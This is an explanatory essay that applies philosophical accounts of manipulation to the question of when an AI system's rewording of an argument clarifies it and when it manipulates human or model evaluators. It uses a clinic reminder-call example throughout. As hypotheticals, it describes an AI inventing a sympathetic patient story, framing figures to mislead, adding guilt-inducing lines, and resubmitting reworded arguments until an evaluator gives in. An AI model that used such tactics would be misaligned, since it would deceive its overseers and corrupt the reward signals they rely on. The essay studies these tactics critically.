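# Telling clarification from manipulation when an argument is reworded

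## What it means to reword an argument without changing its premises

Rewording an argument means changing its language, order or emphasis while trying to keep its reasoning the same. Editors, lawyers, teachers and AI systems that draft text often do this, and the new version often wins more agreement than the old one. If readers agree more because they can now follow the reasoning, most people would call the change a clarification. If they agree more for some reason unconnected with the reasoning, it starts to look like manipulation, though philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) credits Susan Stebbing, Frans van Eemeren and others with a related distinction between convincing, which works through rational argument, and persuading, which works through rhetoric and may be manipulative.

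The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, following the philosopher David Hitchcock, divides an argument into three parts: the premises, which are reasons for a claim; the conclusion, which is that claim; and the inference, which is the step from the premises to the conclusion. In "The forecast is for heavy rain, so you should take an umbrella," the forecast is the premise, the advice is the conclusion, and "so" marks the inference.

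Someone then has to judge whether the argument is good. If an AI system produced it, an evaluator is a person or model whose judgment developers or users rely on to grade, train or approve the system's output. A model judge is an evaluator that is a language model.

Some tasks don't require such judgments, because a program can check the final answer to a maths problem or test a piece of code. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists proofs, open-ended answers and "most of alignment" (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend) among the tasks that have no exact checker. For these, developers can use an evaluator's verdict as the reward, the score that training pushes the system to raise. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies model judges in this role. The evaluator's mistakes can pass into the system. Yue (2026), in *Blind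 Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, analysed 814 training runs in which fairly small language models learned to answer factual questions or abstain. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model trained on its verdicts refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals. Yue could measure the damage because the correct answers can be looked up. Most arguments about what to do have no such answers, so if a rewording persuades the evaluator without improving the argument, training will reward the rewording and there will be no correct answer to check it against. A person who approves an AI system's recommendation after reading it runs the same risk with each decision.

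### Paraphrase and rephrase

Researchers on argumentation distinguish "paraphrase" from "rephrase", though the two words mean nearly the same thing in everyday English. Younis, de Oliveira Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Rephrasing is not arguing, but it is still persuasive*, define paraphrases as passages that convey approximately the same thing in different words. They define rephrase by the speaker's intention to restate something without contradicting it or giving a reason for it. Koszowy, Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of Rephrase in Argumentation*, say that one statement rephrases another when both occupy the same place in the argument and serve the same function there. Neither definition of rephrase requires the meaning to stay the same.

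A phrase like "in other words" doesn't reliably show that a speaker is restating a claim. Younis and colleagues give the example of Claudia, who reports that Ben is stuck in traffic and adds, "In other words, he won't be able to attend the meeting today." The traffic is a reason to believe that Ben will miss the meeting, so Claudia has drawn an inference rather than restated her first claim.

It is very common for a genuine rephrase to change the meaning. Koszowy and colleagues quote the British campaigner Diane Munday on the 1861 Act that made abortion a crime: "This is Victorian," and then, "it's draconian." Both remarks serve the same purpose in her case against the Act, but in the first she calls the law out of date and in the second she calls it harsh. The researchers compared the two words using a language-processing tool that scores similarity by the contexts in which words appear.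 "Victorian" and "draconian" scored 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than "Victorian" and "banana" at 0.17. The nearest neighbour of "Victorian" was "Edwardian", at 0.68. "This is Victorian, it's Edwardian" would have been a fair paraphrase, but it would not have helped Munday's case.

Koszowy and colleagues sorted 161 rephrases from British and American broadcast debates and classed 138 as either narrower or broader than the original statement. If a speaker has called a candidate's tax cut the biggest since the 1980s, "twice as much as before" would be a narrower restatement and "big time" a broader one. The sample is small and the sorting took some judgment; a third analyst who checked a tenth of the material reached substantial but far from perfect agreement. Still, the result suggests that people who restate a claim in debate usually shift its content at least a little.

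Rewording can change a claim substantially within seconds. On 14 November 2015, the day after the terrorist attacks in Paris, the Democratic candidates for US president debated in Des Moines. The moderator, John Dickerson, asked Hillary Clinton whether she agreed with the Republican candidate Marco Rubio that the country was at war with "radical Islam". According to the transcript in the American Presidency Project's *Democratic Candidates Debate in Des Moines, Iowa* (2015), Clinton replied that she did not think "we're at war with Islam", and then that she did not think "we're at war with all Muslims". Dickerson interrupted to point out that Rubio had not said all Muslims. Younis and colleagues count two rephrases, first from Rubio's "radical Islam" to Clinton's "Islam", and then from her "Islam" to "all Muslims". Neither is a paraphrase, because each step includes more people, and someone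 could consistently accept Rubio's statement but reject the claim that the country is at war with all Muslims.

The exchange resembles a straw man, the fallacy of attacking a distorted version of what an opponent said. *Straw man as misuse of rephrase* (2018) examines it through an example from the same election's candidate debates. One speaker asserts something, and a second restates it with altered content and then denies the restatement. The rest of the transcript, though, supports a more charitable reading of Clinton's reply. Her next words, before Dickerson interrupted, were that the country was at war with jihadists. She went on to say that the United States needed Muslim countries in its coalition, and that people there would hear candidates who "basically shortcut it to say we are somehow against Islam". On that reading, she was objecting to what Rubio's phrase would suggest to a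 particular audience, but she had still denied a statement he had not made.

Dickerson noticed the change at once, but he had asked the question and was listening for the answer. In the experiments of Younis and colleagues, participants tended to see a statement and its rephrase as very similar in content. Specialists can overlook differences too. In *“Fake News” in Reformulated Messages*, Welle and Koszowy (2025) compare a *Times of Israel* headline, "Netanyahu acknowledges Israel losing online 'propaganda war,' should be doing more", with InfoWars's version, "Netanyahu declares war on free speech as Israel's propaganda efforts falter". They treat the two as equivalent in content, with stronger language in the second. That is hard to accept, because only the second headline accuses Netanyahu of attacking free speech. The impression that two versions have the same content is therefore weak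 evidence that they do.

A better check is to write the argument out, which informal logicians call standardizing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the analyst lists the premises and the conclusion, drops digressions and repetition, turns rhetorical questions into statements, clarifies vague wording and adds unstated assumptions. If two versions yield the same list and the same inference, they are the same argument. Because standardizing discards order, repetition and stress, which are among the things a rewording changes, it can show that the reasoning is unchanged but can't explain why one version wins more agreement than another.

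### One argument in four wordings

Suppose that an AI system advises a clinic to telephone patients before their appointments. Written out, its argument is short:

1. Without reminder calls, patients miss 20 appointments in every 100. With calls, they miss 15.
2. Making 100 calls costs £50.
3. Each missed appointment wastes £30.
4. So the calls pay: they save more than they cost.

The inference is arithmetic. Five fewer missed appointments at £30 each save £150, which is £100 more than the calls cost. The advice that the clinic should make the calls needs one more premise, that the clinic should do things that save more than they cost. The AI system leaves this premise out because it seems obvious. Arguments constantly rely on implicit premises like this one, and an evaluator has to assess them along with the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Humane Society co-ordinator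 who supported a prison sentence for an organiser of dog fights, arguing that the usual minor penalties were not enough of a deterrent. The co-ordinator assumed that penalties ought to deter and that prison would deter better, and the argument fails for anyone who rejects either assumption.

The AI system's first draft is convoluted:

> Patients miss 20 of every 100 appointments without telephone reminders and 15 of every 100 with them. Each missed appointment costs the clinic £30 and every 100 calls cost £50, so the calls save more than they cost.

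A second version is clear:

> Patients miss 20 of every 100 appointments without reminder calls and 15 with them. Each missed appointment wastes £30, so preventing 5 saves 5 × £30 = £150. Making 100 calls costs £50, so the calls save more than they cost.

A third is vivid:

> Maria forgot her appointment in March. By the time she came back in September, the cancer had spread too far to treat. A phone call would have cost 50p. Calls cut missed appointments from 20 to 15 in every 100. Each missed appointment wastes £30, and 100 calls cost £50, so the calls save more than they cost.

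The fourth, the emphatic version, changes what comes first and what comes last:

> Reminder calls cut missed appointments by a quarter. Patients now miss 20 in every 100 appointments, and with calls they would miss 15. Each missed appointment wastes £30, and making 100 calls costs £50, so the calls save more than they cost.

The clear version contains a figure that the draft lacks, £150, but this isn't a new premise, because a patient reader could have calculated it from the numbers already in the draft.

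"A quarter fewer" also follows from the figures, since 15 is three quarters of 20. The emphatic version keeps both numbers, which matters because a fall from 4 missed appointments to 3 in every 100 is also a quarter fewer. At £30 an appointment, that fall would save £30 but cost £50. If the AI system had written only "a quarter fewer", without the 20 and the 15, it would have replaced a premise that supports the conclusion with a broader one that does not.

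### Stated and suggested premises

The vivid version adds premises, which is easy to miss because it keeps every figure and the conclusion. Some are stated premises, meaning claims that the text openly makes: Maria missed an appointment, and her doctors found the cancer too late. If the AI system invented her, those claims are false. Others are suggested premises, meaning claims that the text leads readers to supply and to count in favour of the conclusion. The main one is that missed appointments harm patients' health.

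This kind of suggestion needs no words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an advertisement titled "Just Add Vodka", in which a gigantic bottle splashes its contents over a sleepy village. Inside the splash, the village has become a city of skyscrapers, nightclubs and restaurants. Nobody states that vodka can make a dull life exciting, but once the analyst writes that down as a premise, anyone can see that it is doubtful.

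The same exercise shows that Maria's story also suggests a 50p call would have brought her to the clinic in March, but the argument's own figures make this unlikely. Of the 20 patients in every 100 who would miss their appointments without a call, 15 miss them even with one, so a call would have given Maria about a one in four chance of attending.

The claim about health may well be true, at least for some appointments, but it is a new reason, as changing one number shows. If a missed appointment wasted £8 instead of £30, the calls would save £40 and cost £50, and readers of the clear version would have to give up the conclusion. Someone who had read about Maria might still reasonably support the calls, because concern for patients' health does not depend on the £30.

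Deciding what a text suggests takes interpretation, and the principle of charity, the usual rule for interpreting arguments, can mislead here. It favours the reading that makes an argument as credible as possible, often by adding only the weakest unstated premise that will connect the stated ones to the conclusion. The financial argument is complete without any claim about health, so a charitable analyst could treat Maria's story as irrelevant to the argument and report that the premises have not changed. That is fair to the writer, but it misses what may be persuading the reader. For images that are open to several readings, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends identifying all the plausible interpretations and evaluating each. This approach also suits stories better than charity does, so an analyst should assess the vivid version both with and without the health premise.

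The premises of the two versions have to be compared before anyone alleges manipulation. Suppose that evaluators accept the vivid version more often than the clear one. They may be responding to the emotional wording, or to an extra reason that the clear version left out. Whether that reason is a good one depends on evidence about how often a missed appointment delays a diagnosis and how often a call would have prevented it. The AI system could state the health premise openly and support it. The clear version should then include the premise too, and any remaining difference in agreement would be easier to attribute to wording. An AI system that leaves the premise unstated, where nobody will think to ask for the evidence, may still be manipulating its readers. The problem would then start with the added premise, and comparing the two versions as if they differed only in style would hide it.

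It is not always this easy to tell a wording from a suggestion. The emphatic version puts the cost last, which might suggest that £50 is trivial, and some philosophers doubt that any wording is neutral. One practical test is whether the suggested claim would need evidence of its own. A reader can judge whether £50 is trivial by comparing it with the £150 that the other figures yield, but would need further evidence to judge whether missed appointments make people ill, because no figure in the argument bears on that.

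## The view that manipulation bypasses reason or hides from it

Suppose the AI system states its health premise openly in every version of the reminder-call argument, and evaluators still accept the vivid version more often than the clear one. The wording is then the likely cause, but whether this is manipulation depends on how we define manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, describes what seems to be the most popular account among philosophers, that manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. He traces the idea to Lawrence Stern's work in the 1970s.

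Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, rejects this account but gives a useful definition of the capacities. They are the abilities to assess beliefs by logic, weigh options by one's beliefs and values, revise these in light of new information, and act on the result. An influence bypasses these capacities if it works without engaging them, and subverts them if it engages them but makes them work badly.

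The case for this account starts by contrasting manipulation with rational persuasion, which means changing someone's mind by giving reasons. A person who hears reasons can check the premises, question the inference, weigh the conclusion against other things she values, and say no, so her own reasoning controls the outcome. If manipulation differs from rational persuasion, it seems that it must influence her in a way her reasoning doesn't control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates this with subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a message that viewers never notice gets them to drink Coke. Real subliminal messages almost certainly don't work this well, but if they did, they would sell a harmful drink as easily as a harmless one.

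The same worry applies to evaluators. Developers use an evaluator because they expect her to accept sound arguments and reject flawed ones. If a wording can get her to agree in a way that her reasoning doesn't control, it could probably also get her to accept a flawed argument, and the developers would learn much less from her agreement.

Philosophers have used "bypassing" to mean at least three things: that an influence doesn't engage reasoning at all, that it affects reasoning through something other than a reason, or that it escapes the person's notice. These definitions lead to very different verdicts on the reminder-call versions.

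### Influence that doesn't engage reasoning

The most literal reading covers cases like one Gorin takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. A dean who wants an academic named Beth to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her into valuing hard work, and her reasoning plays no part in the change.

On this reading, a rewording is manipulative only if it changes the evaluator's verdict without her having to understand or think about the text. None of the four reminder-call versions does this. Even Maria's story works only on evaluators who understand it and connect the phone call she never got with her late diagnosis. A meaningless string of characters that raised a model judge's score might count, but adding one to an argument isn't rewording it.

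Eric Cave, another philosopher discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also counts appeals to unconscious motives as manipulation. An evaluator might approve the vivid version because of an unacknowledged wish to seem caring. That would qualify, but nobody could tell by reading the text.

The literal reading is too narrow, because many familiar kinds of manipulation work only if the other person reasons. Gorin imagines a presidential candidate, Jones, who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to attract religious conservatives. Jones expects these voters to infer that he is like them and to treat this as a reason to vote for him. If they couldn't draw that inference, his plan would fail.

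### Influence that isn't a reason

On a looser reading, the person does deliberate, but the manipulator introduces something non-rational into her deliberation. This fits the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals".

On this view, a reworded argument would be manipulative to the extent that it wins agreement through anything other than a reason for the conclusion. The vivid version would be manipulative if evaluators accepted it out of pity for Maria. The emphatic version would be too, because putting "by a quarter" first is not evidence that the calls pay. Even the clear version would be manipulative if some evaluators accepted it because they enjoy tidy prose, so this criterion would rule out almost every way of writing.

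The view also counts much innocent behaviour as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic warnings about smoking or texting while driving, which don't seem manipulative even when they tell people nothing new. Another example is appealing to the Golden Rule. Someone who does this often asks the listener to imagine how an action would feel to the person affected, which may work more through feeling than through facts. Cohen adds smiling at a clerk and dressing smartly for a job interview. Most people would call wearing a suit to an interview "dressing appropriately", even though a suit is poor evidence of how someone will work.

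A defender can reply that emotions are often part of reasoning. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, point out that philosophers have long treated some emotional responses, such as a negative reaction to an injustice, as rational. A smoker who can recite the risks but has never worried about them arguably gives them too little weight, and a photograph of a diseased lung might correct that. Maria's story could similarly help an evaluator who reads "5 in every 100" without picturing any patients.

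This reply avoids classing the warnings and the Golden Rule as manipulation, but most of the original problem remains. The defender still has to say which emotional appeals engage reason and which bypass it, and the word "bypass" doesn't help with that.

The philosopher Jason Hanna has suggested another way to exclude innocent influences, which is to call an influence manipulation only if it makes deliberation worse. In his paper, Gorin mostly tests whether any idea of this kind can work. He starts with what he calls active interference, in which the manipulator produces a state of mind that stops the person from reasoning properly. In one of his examples, officials who want more power frighten the public through a compliant media and then propose a bill as a security measure. The frightened citizens give too much weight to safety, so the bill passes with little opposition.

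The vivid version might interfere with evaluators in this way. An evaluator who is upset about Maria may not notice that 15 of the 20 patients who would miss their appointments without a call miss them even with one. The emphatic version is unlikely to upset anyone. If it misleads, it probably exploits a habit evaluators already have, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes first.

### The doctor who gave the death rate

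Gorin argues that exploiting an existing flaw can also be manipulation, and his main example depends on wording. Ms Jackson is ninety and very ill, and her doctor, Dr Rasmussin, expects her to live six months at most. One of her lesser ailments is curable, but the treatment is expensive and scarce. Dr Rasmussin thinks it would be wasted on her and doesn't intend to provide it. Ms Jackson believes that no treatment is futile if it might improve her health or extend her life, so she insists on having it. Dr Rasmussin tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do, though both statements are true. She decides it is too risky and "refuses" it, and she stays on good terms with her doctor.

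Some evidence suggests that real patients respond to this change of wording too. Dr Rasmussin didn't make Ms Jackson too frightened to think, and he didn't create the bias he relied on. Gorin concludes that manipulation doesn't require active interference.

Gorin mentions in a note that Ms Jackson couldn't really refuse the treatment, because Dr Rasmussin was never going to provide it. The doctor therefore hides something more important than the survival rate, which may be part of why his behaviour seems manipulative. Suppose instead that he would provide the treatment if she kept insisting, and chooses to state the death rate so that she won't. This still looks like manipulation, and now only the wording can explain why.

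A defender could cover Ms Jackson's case by saying that manipulation is any process that stops people's reasoning from serving their own ends. She wants every chance of better health, and the doctor's wording led her to give one up. Gorin offers two counterexamples. In one, a doctor uses the same kind of wording to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that fits the patient's considered judgment, which depression has made hard to act on. Gorin thinks the wording is still manipulation, though not wrong, even when it serves the patient's ends. In the other, Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if there were no God, and his cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, shows him the most powerful arguments for atheism. Jacques thinks them over calmly, accepts them and kills himself. His reasoning worked as it should, given what he already believed.

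A defender could insist that Jacques's reasoning still failed, because it led him to do something he had no good reason to do. Gorin rejects this last version too, because he thinks even sound arguments can be used to manipulate.

Gorin expects some readers to deny that the doctor manipulates the depressed patient, but the example still matters for evaluators. Suppose evaluators tend to dismiss any improvement that sounds small, and the phrase "by a quarter" gets them to accept the reminder calls, which do save more than they cost. Their verdict is now correct, but it doesn't show that they could have told this argument from a bad one. A fall from 4 missed appointments to 3 is also a quarter, and at that rate the calls would lose money.

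### Hidden influence and the disclosure criterion

Ms Jackson's case suggests a different idea, which is that the doctor's wording worked because she didn't see what he was doing. Ware (1981), in *The Concept of Manipulation*, proposed an early account along these lines. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, sets out its four conditions for saying that A manipulated B:

1. A changes B's tastes or values, what B chooses, or B's reasons for choosing it.
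2. A limits or "structures" B's alternatives, for example by withholding information, to make the choice A wants more likely.
3. B doesn't know or doesn't understand how A is affecting the choice.
4. People would normally hold someone in A's position morally responsible for the results.

The third condition separates manipulation from other kinds of influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) develop a similar view in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of", and argue that the deeper harm of online manipulation is to people's autonomy.

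Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects the view that manipulation is always hidden but explains its appeal. Persuasion and coercion both happen in the open, because a persuader has to give you his reasons and a robber has to make his threat known. If manipulation is always hidden, that distinguishes it from both. The view also explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, since people can't reflect critically on an influence they don't notice.

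The philosopher Alan Strudler describes manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". This suggests testing any rewording that wins more agreement by asking whether the gain would remain if someone told the evaluator what had changed and why.

The explanation has to include both the change and the reason for it. An evaluator who learns only that the AI system moved a phrase to the front may not see why that matters. She also needs to know that the system moved it because "a quarter" sounds larger than "5 in every 100". If training, rather than a person, selected the wording, the honest explanation may only be that evaluators accepted this version more often.

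If Dr Rasmussin told Ms Jackson that 90% of patients survive, and that he had given her the death rate because he thought it would put her off the treatment, she would probably change her decision and ask for it again.

The explanation for the clear version would be something like "I did the multiplication for you to make the argument easier to follow." An evaluator who hears this has little reason to change her mind, because she can check that 5 × £30 is £150.

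The vivid version is harder to assess. If the AI system invented Maria, disclosure would reveal a false premise, and any agreement that depended on her being real ought to disappear. This would not show that the style was manipulative. If Maria is a real patient and the system explains that it chose her because sad stories win support, some evaluators would feel that it had played on their sympathy and would change their verdict. Others might answer that her story made them take a real risk seriously, and keep theirs. The criterion therefore gives different results for different evaluators, depending on how the story affected them.

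An evaluator who learns why the emphatic version puts "by a quarter" first can check the rest of the text, where she will find savings of £150 and a cost of £50. She will probably still accept the argument. This is a problem for the criterion, because the emphasis may have persuaded her the first time and the arithmetic the second. If she still agrees after the disclosure, she can now defend her view, but that doesn't show that she first agreed for the same reasons.

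People can also make the opposite mistake. When they hear that someone reworded a text to get their agreement, they may become suspicious and reject a change that did help them understand it. The answers above are guesses about how evaluators would react, and experiments could prove them wrong.

Even the convoluted draft can fail. Suppose again that a missed appointment wastes only £8, so that the calls cost more than they save. The AI system changes the figure but keeps the rest of the draft, including the conclusion that the calls save more than they cost. An evaluator who doesn't do the multiplication may accept this. She would stop agreeing if the system told her, "I left out the total because it would have shown you that the calls lose money." On this criterion, then, a writer can manipulate by being hard to follow, even though people tend to associate manipulation with eloquence.

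### Editing that readers don't notice

Readers seldom notice good editing. Someone who reads only the clear version doesn't know there was a convoluted draft or how the change affected her, and couldn't easily find out. If hidden influence is enough for manipulation, her editor has manipulated her.

Few people would accept that conclusion, and the covert view doesn't have to lead to it. Klenk notes that an influence can go unnoticed without anyone trying to hide it, as when a nurse assists in an operation on you. Such influence isn't manipulative, and he says that defenders of the covert view treat hiddenness as necessary but not sufficient for manipulation. The editor also doesn't seem manipulative under Ware's conditions, because the clear version gives readers one more figure than the draft and withholds nothing. The case would be different if the editor had deleted the fact that 15 patients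 in every 100 would still miss their appointments.

Strudler's phrase "only because" explains the difference best. The clear version happens to go unnoticed, but its effect doesn't depend on that. A teacher could show a class both versions, point out the added multiplication, and expect the students to find the second one just as helpful. Dr Rasmussin could not have shown Ms Jackson both percentages and expected the same result. The disclosure criterion is therefore a better guide than asking whether the reader noticed the change, because it tests whether the effect depends on the reader being unaware of its cause.

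Editing is harder to defend when it makes a text feel easier to read but no better understood, because a reader may take that ease as a sign that the argument is sound. If she would withdraw her agreement on learning that this had happened, the edit fails the criterion, even if it was an ordinary one. The same edit could therefore help one reader follow the argument and merely reassure another.

Knowing that editors exist, or that developers train AI systems to produce text people approve of, is also not enough, because it doesn't tell a reader which sentence is affecting her or how.

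### Manipulation in the open

The most serious objection to the covert view is that some manipulation isn't hidden. Children nag their parents, teenagers pressure their friends to smoke, and people make each other feel guilty, usually without concealing what they want. Klenk repeats the philosopher Anne Barnhill's example of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York that her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her she will make her parents "sick with fear". She feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice could know exactly what Mike is doing and still give in.

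Klenk adds an example in which knowing the method doesn't help. Zaire is an expert in targeted advertising who has never planned to have children. As she approaches thirty, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision.

Defenders of the covert view have several replies. Jongepier and Klenk suggest that defenders could classify guilt trips and other pressure as coercion. This might fit a parent who threatens to cut off contact, but advertisements for prams don't force anyone to do anything. Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield argue that the manipulator hides his intention, or at least leaves himself able to deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a teenager who nags for a new phone and whose intention is obvious. A defender might also say that Zaire knows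 about the influence only in a detached way and loses sight of it when the advertisements affect her. That may be true of some people, but it uses "hidden" in a much broader sense than usual.

Klenk also objects that requiring manipulation to be hidden successfully makes it depend too much on the target. On this view, if a car buyer sees through a salesman's appeal to his pride, no manipulation has taken place, even though the salesman did exactly what he would have done with a less alert customer. The requirement might even put some of the blame on people who fail to notice manipulation, and encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

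The objection is fair if the question is how to judge the salesman. Defenders could redefine manipulation as attempted hidden influence, though Klenk notes that Susser and colleagues reject this change. But developers also need to know whether they can trust an evaluator's verdict, and that depends partly on whether she saw through the wording. A failed attempt may reveal something bad about the AI system without affecting her verdict.

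Open manipulation is a bigger problem for the disclosure criterion. Suppose the AI system ends the vivid version with "If you reject this, you can explain your decision to the next Maria." Every evaluator will see that the sentence is meant to make her feel guilty, so an explanation would tell her nothing new, and the gain in agreement might survive completely. Strudler calls his description of manipulation sufficient but "not exhaustive", and the criterion has the same limit. A gain that disappears when someone explains the wording is a good sign of manipulation, provided the explanation didn't simply make the evaluator suspicious, but the wording may still be manipulative if the gain survives.

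The added sentence is objectionable, regardless of any secrecy, because an evaluator could reject the calls and have nothing to feel guilty about. She might have found, for example, that the clinic could prevent more missed appointments by spending the £50 on text messages.

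## The view that manipulation induces a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention

If the sentence about "the next Maria" makes an evaluator feel guilty for rejecting the reminder calls on good grounds, her guilt is a mistake. Some philosophers think that mistakes like this make an influence manipulative. On their view, the mistake can be a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or attention to the wrong thing, and the influence is manipulative whether or not it engages her reasoning or she notices it.

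Robert Noggle proposed an influential version of this view in 1996. He argued that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that acting manipulatively means trying to make someone fall short of them. Noggle calls this the trickery account in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation. On this account, deception is one of several kinds of manipulation, the kind that tricks a person into a false belief.

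The account explains open manipulation well. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill defends a modified version of it and compares the guilt trip that Janice's father gives her with a case in which Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Her father spends the weekend telling her that she did wrong and should return the money, and she feels very guilty and gives it back. He is as open and persistent as before, but few people would call this manipulation, because now she has something to feel guilty about.

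### A standard for each kind of rewording

Noggle's standards match, roughly, the three kinds of rewording that are hardest to judge. Beliefs should be true, which bears on clarity. Emotions should suit the situation, which bears on vividness. Attention should go to whatever is most relevant to the choice, which bears on emphasis. (Noggle's own list had desires in place of attention, and he treated relevance as a further standard for beliefs and emotions.)

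An evaluator who reads the clear version of the reminder-call argument comes to believe that the calls save £150 and cost £50. If the premises are true, so is her belief, and the rewording has not harmed her. A reader who skips the arithmetic in the convoluted £8 draft ends up with the false belief that the calls save more than they cost. A clear text can also leave a reader with the false belief that she has checked the reasoning, when she has only found it easy to read.

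Noggle judges emotions by whether they are appropriate. The thesis *Manipulation and Influence* identifies appropriateness with what philosophers call fittingness. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and anger at a friend is fitting if he betrayed you. An emotion can be fitting and still be morally objectionable, as when someone is amused by a sexist joke that is funny.

This standard helps to distinguish manipulative appeals to emotion from innocent ones, which the bypassing view did not explain how to do. Barnhill quotes Noggle's example of one person vividly describing starving children in Rwanda so that another will feel sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. Noggle denies that this is manipulation, even though the method may not be rational persuasion. Similarly, Maria's story could help evaluators take a real danger seriously. It would become manipulative if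 the AI system used it to frighten them as much as would be warranted if most missed appointments ended like hers.

Noggle illustrates relevance with two friends, Hansel and Gretel, who take turns choosing a restaurant. On Gretel's turn she picks one that Hansel dislikes, and he sulks until she gives in. His sulking gets her to give his preferences more weight than they deserve on her turn. It doesn't change her beliefs, because she already knew what he liked.

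The emphatic version of the reminder-call argument could have a similar effect by putting "by a quarter" first. Whether the calls pay depends on how £150 compares with £50, so an evaluator who decides because of "a quarter" has attended too much to a less relevant figure. But if she reads on and compares the two sums, her attention isn't faulty and the sentence order hasn't misled her. On this view, whether the emphatic version is suspect depends on how the order affects her, whereas on the looser version of the bypassing view it was suspect simply because word order isn't a reason.

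A rewording can violate more than one standard. Maria's story would do so if it frightened evaluators too much and distracted them from the figures.

Noggle argues that not all manipulation is deception, so truth cannot be the only standard. His example is the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US presidential election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion. He finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. But the voice-over implied that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war, a premise that could be false. Hansel's sulking is a better example, because he can get his way without suggesting anything untrue.

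### Bad reasons, confusion and nagging

Other philosophers say the fault lies in the reasons a manipulator offers. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that manipulators knowingly offer "bad reasons, disguised as good". Her description fits many misleading arguments, such as when an AI system presents Maria's case as typical though it knows the case is very unusual.

However, some manipulation involves no disguised reasons. Barnhill's counterexample is a homeowner who bakes cookies before showing the house to buyers, because the smell will make them more inclined to make an offer. The smell influences them without being presented as a reason. In *Manipulation and Influence*, the counterexample is Bill, who wants a promotion that his colleague Ben might get instead. Bill gives Ben several sound reasons to leave the company without mentioning the promotion, and Ben leaves.

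Noggle's account covers both cases, because the buyers want the house partly for its smell on one afternoon, and Ben decides without the most relevant fact. An AI system could treat an evaluator as Bill treats Ben, by giving only sound reasons for reminder calls while leaving out evidence that text messages would prevent more missed appointments for the same money.

Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation uses non-rational means to make deliberation worse. This shifts the focus from the state people end up in to how they get there. An example Barnhill takes from the political theorist Robert Goodin shows why that might matter. A member of Congress gives a speech full of acronyms and government programmes that most citizens have never heard of. Then she shows a chart with a single red line pointing down and says that if the bill passes, "the economy tanks." Her listeners are desperate for something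 they can understand, so they accept the summary. It might be true, but she has made them worse at judging it. A rewording could do this to an evaluator by adding so much detail to the reminder-call argument that she gives up and reads only the last line.

Barnhill's own modification concerns the target's interests. Under her 2014 definition, manipulation makes people fall short of the standards in ways that typically aren't in their self-interest, or probably aren't on this occasion. She adds this condition because of cases like one she invents about George W. Bush, in which he invades Iraq because an adviser tells him that decisions that look tough will help him win re-election. His motives are far too selfish, but Barnhill thinks the adviser has informed and advised him rather than manipulated him.

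The extra condition is awkward to apply to evaluators, who usually have no personal stake in, for example, whether a clinic telephones its patients. An evaluator does have an interest in doing her job well, but if that interest counts, every error goes against it and the condition excludes very little.

Noggle has since extended his account. The summary of his 2025 book on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, describes manipulation as influence that introduces a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. He calls this the mistake account, and it covers pressure as well as trickery. Nagging need not leave anyone with a false belief or an unfitting emotion, but Noggle argues that people who give in to it act against their better judgment, which is also a mistake.

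Rewording can be a form of nagging. Suppose an evaluator rejects the reminder calls, and the AI system keeps resubmitting the same argument in new words until she approves the sixth version to be rid of it. None of the six versions need contain anything misleading, and she may still think the argument is bad. It is hard to say what went wrong on the trickery account, but on the mistake account, her mistake was approving something she believes she should have rejected. Whether all manipulative pressure works by weakening people's resolve in this way is disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the question open.

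### Exploiting reason rather than bypassing it

In 2025 work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. They do this by using their targets' practical agency, roughly the ability to decide what to do by considering reasons. When someone manipulates us, Renzo writes, that capacity is "not extinguished, but exploited".

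This is almost the opposite of bypassing a person's reasoning, because it depends on that reasoning. The dean who has Beth brainwashed doesn't need her to think, and his plan would work equally well if she were bad at it. Suppose instead that an AI system knows that calls would cut missed appointments only from 4 to 3 in every 100, and writes that they cut them "by a quarter". An evaluator reasons that a quarter is a large share, that each missed appointment wastes £30, and that calls are cheap, so the clinic should make them. If she had ignored the figure or been unable to connect it with the cost, the wording would have had no effect.

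This helps explain why careful evaluators can still be misled. More thought protects them if it leads them to ask for the missing numbers, but not if they only think harder about the numbers they have.

Renzo also counts cases where people do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. This covers the evaluator who is right to accept the original argument but does so only because "a quarter" sounds impressive.

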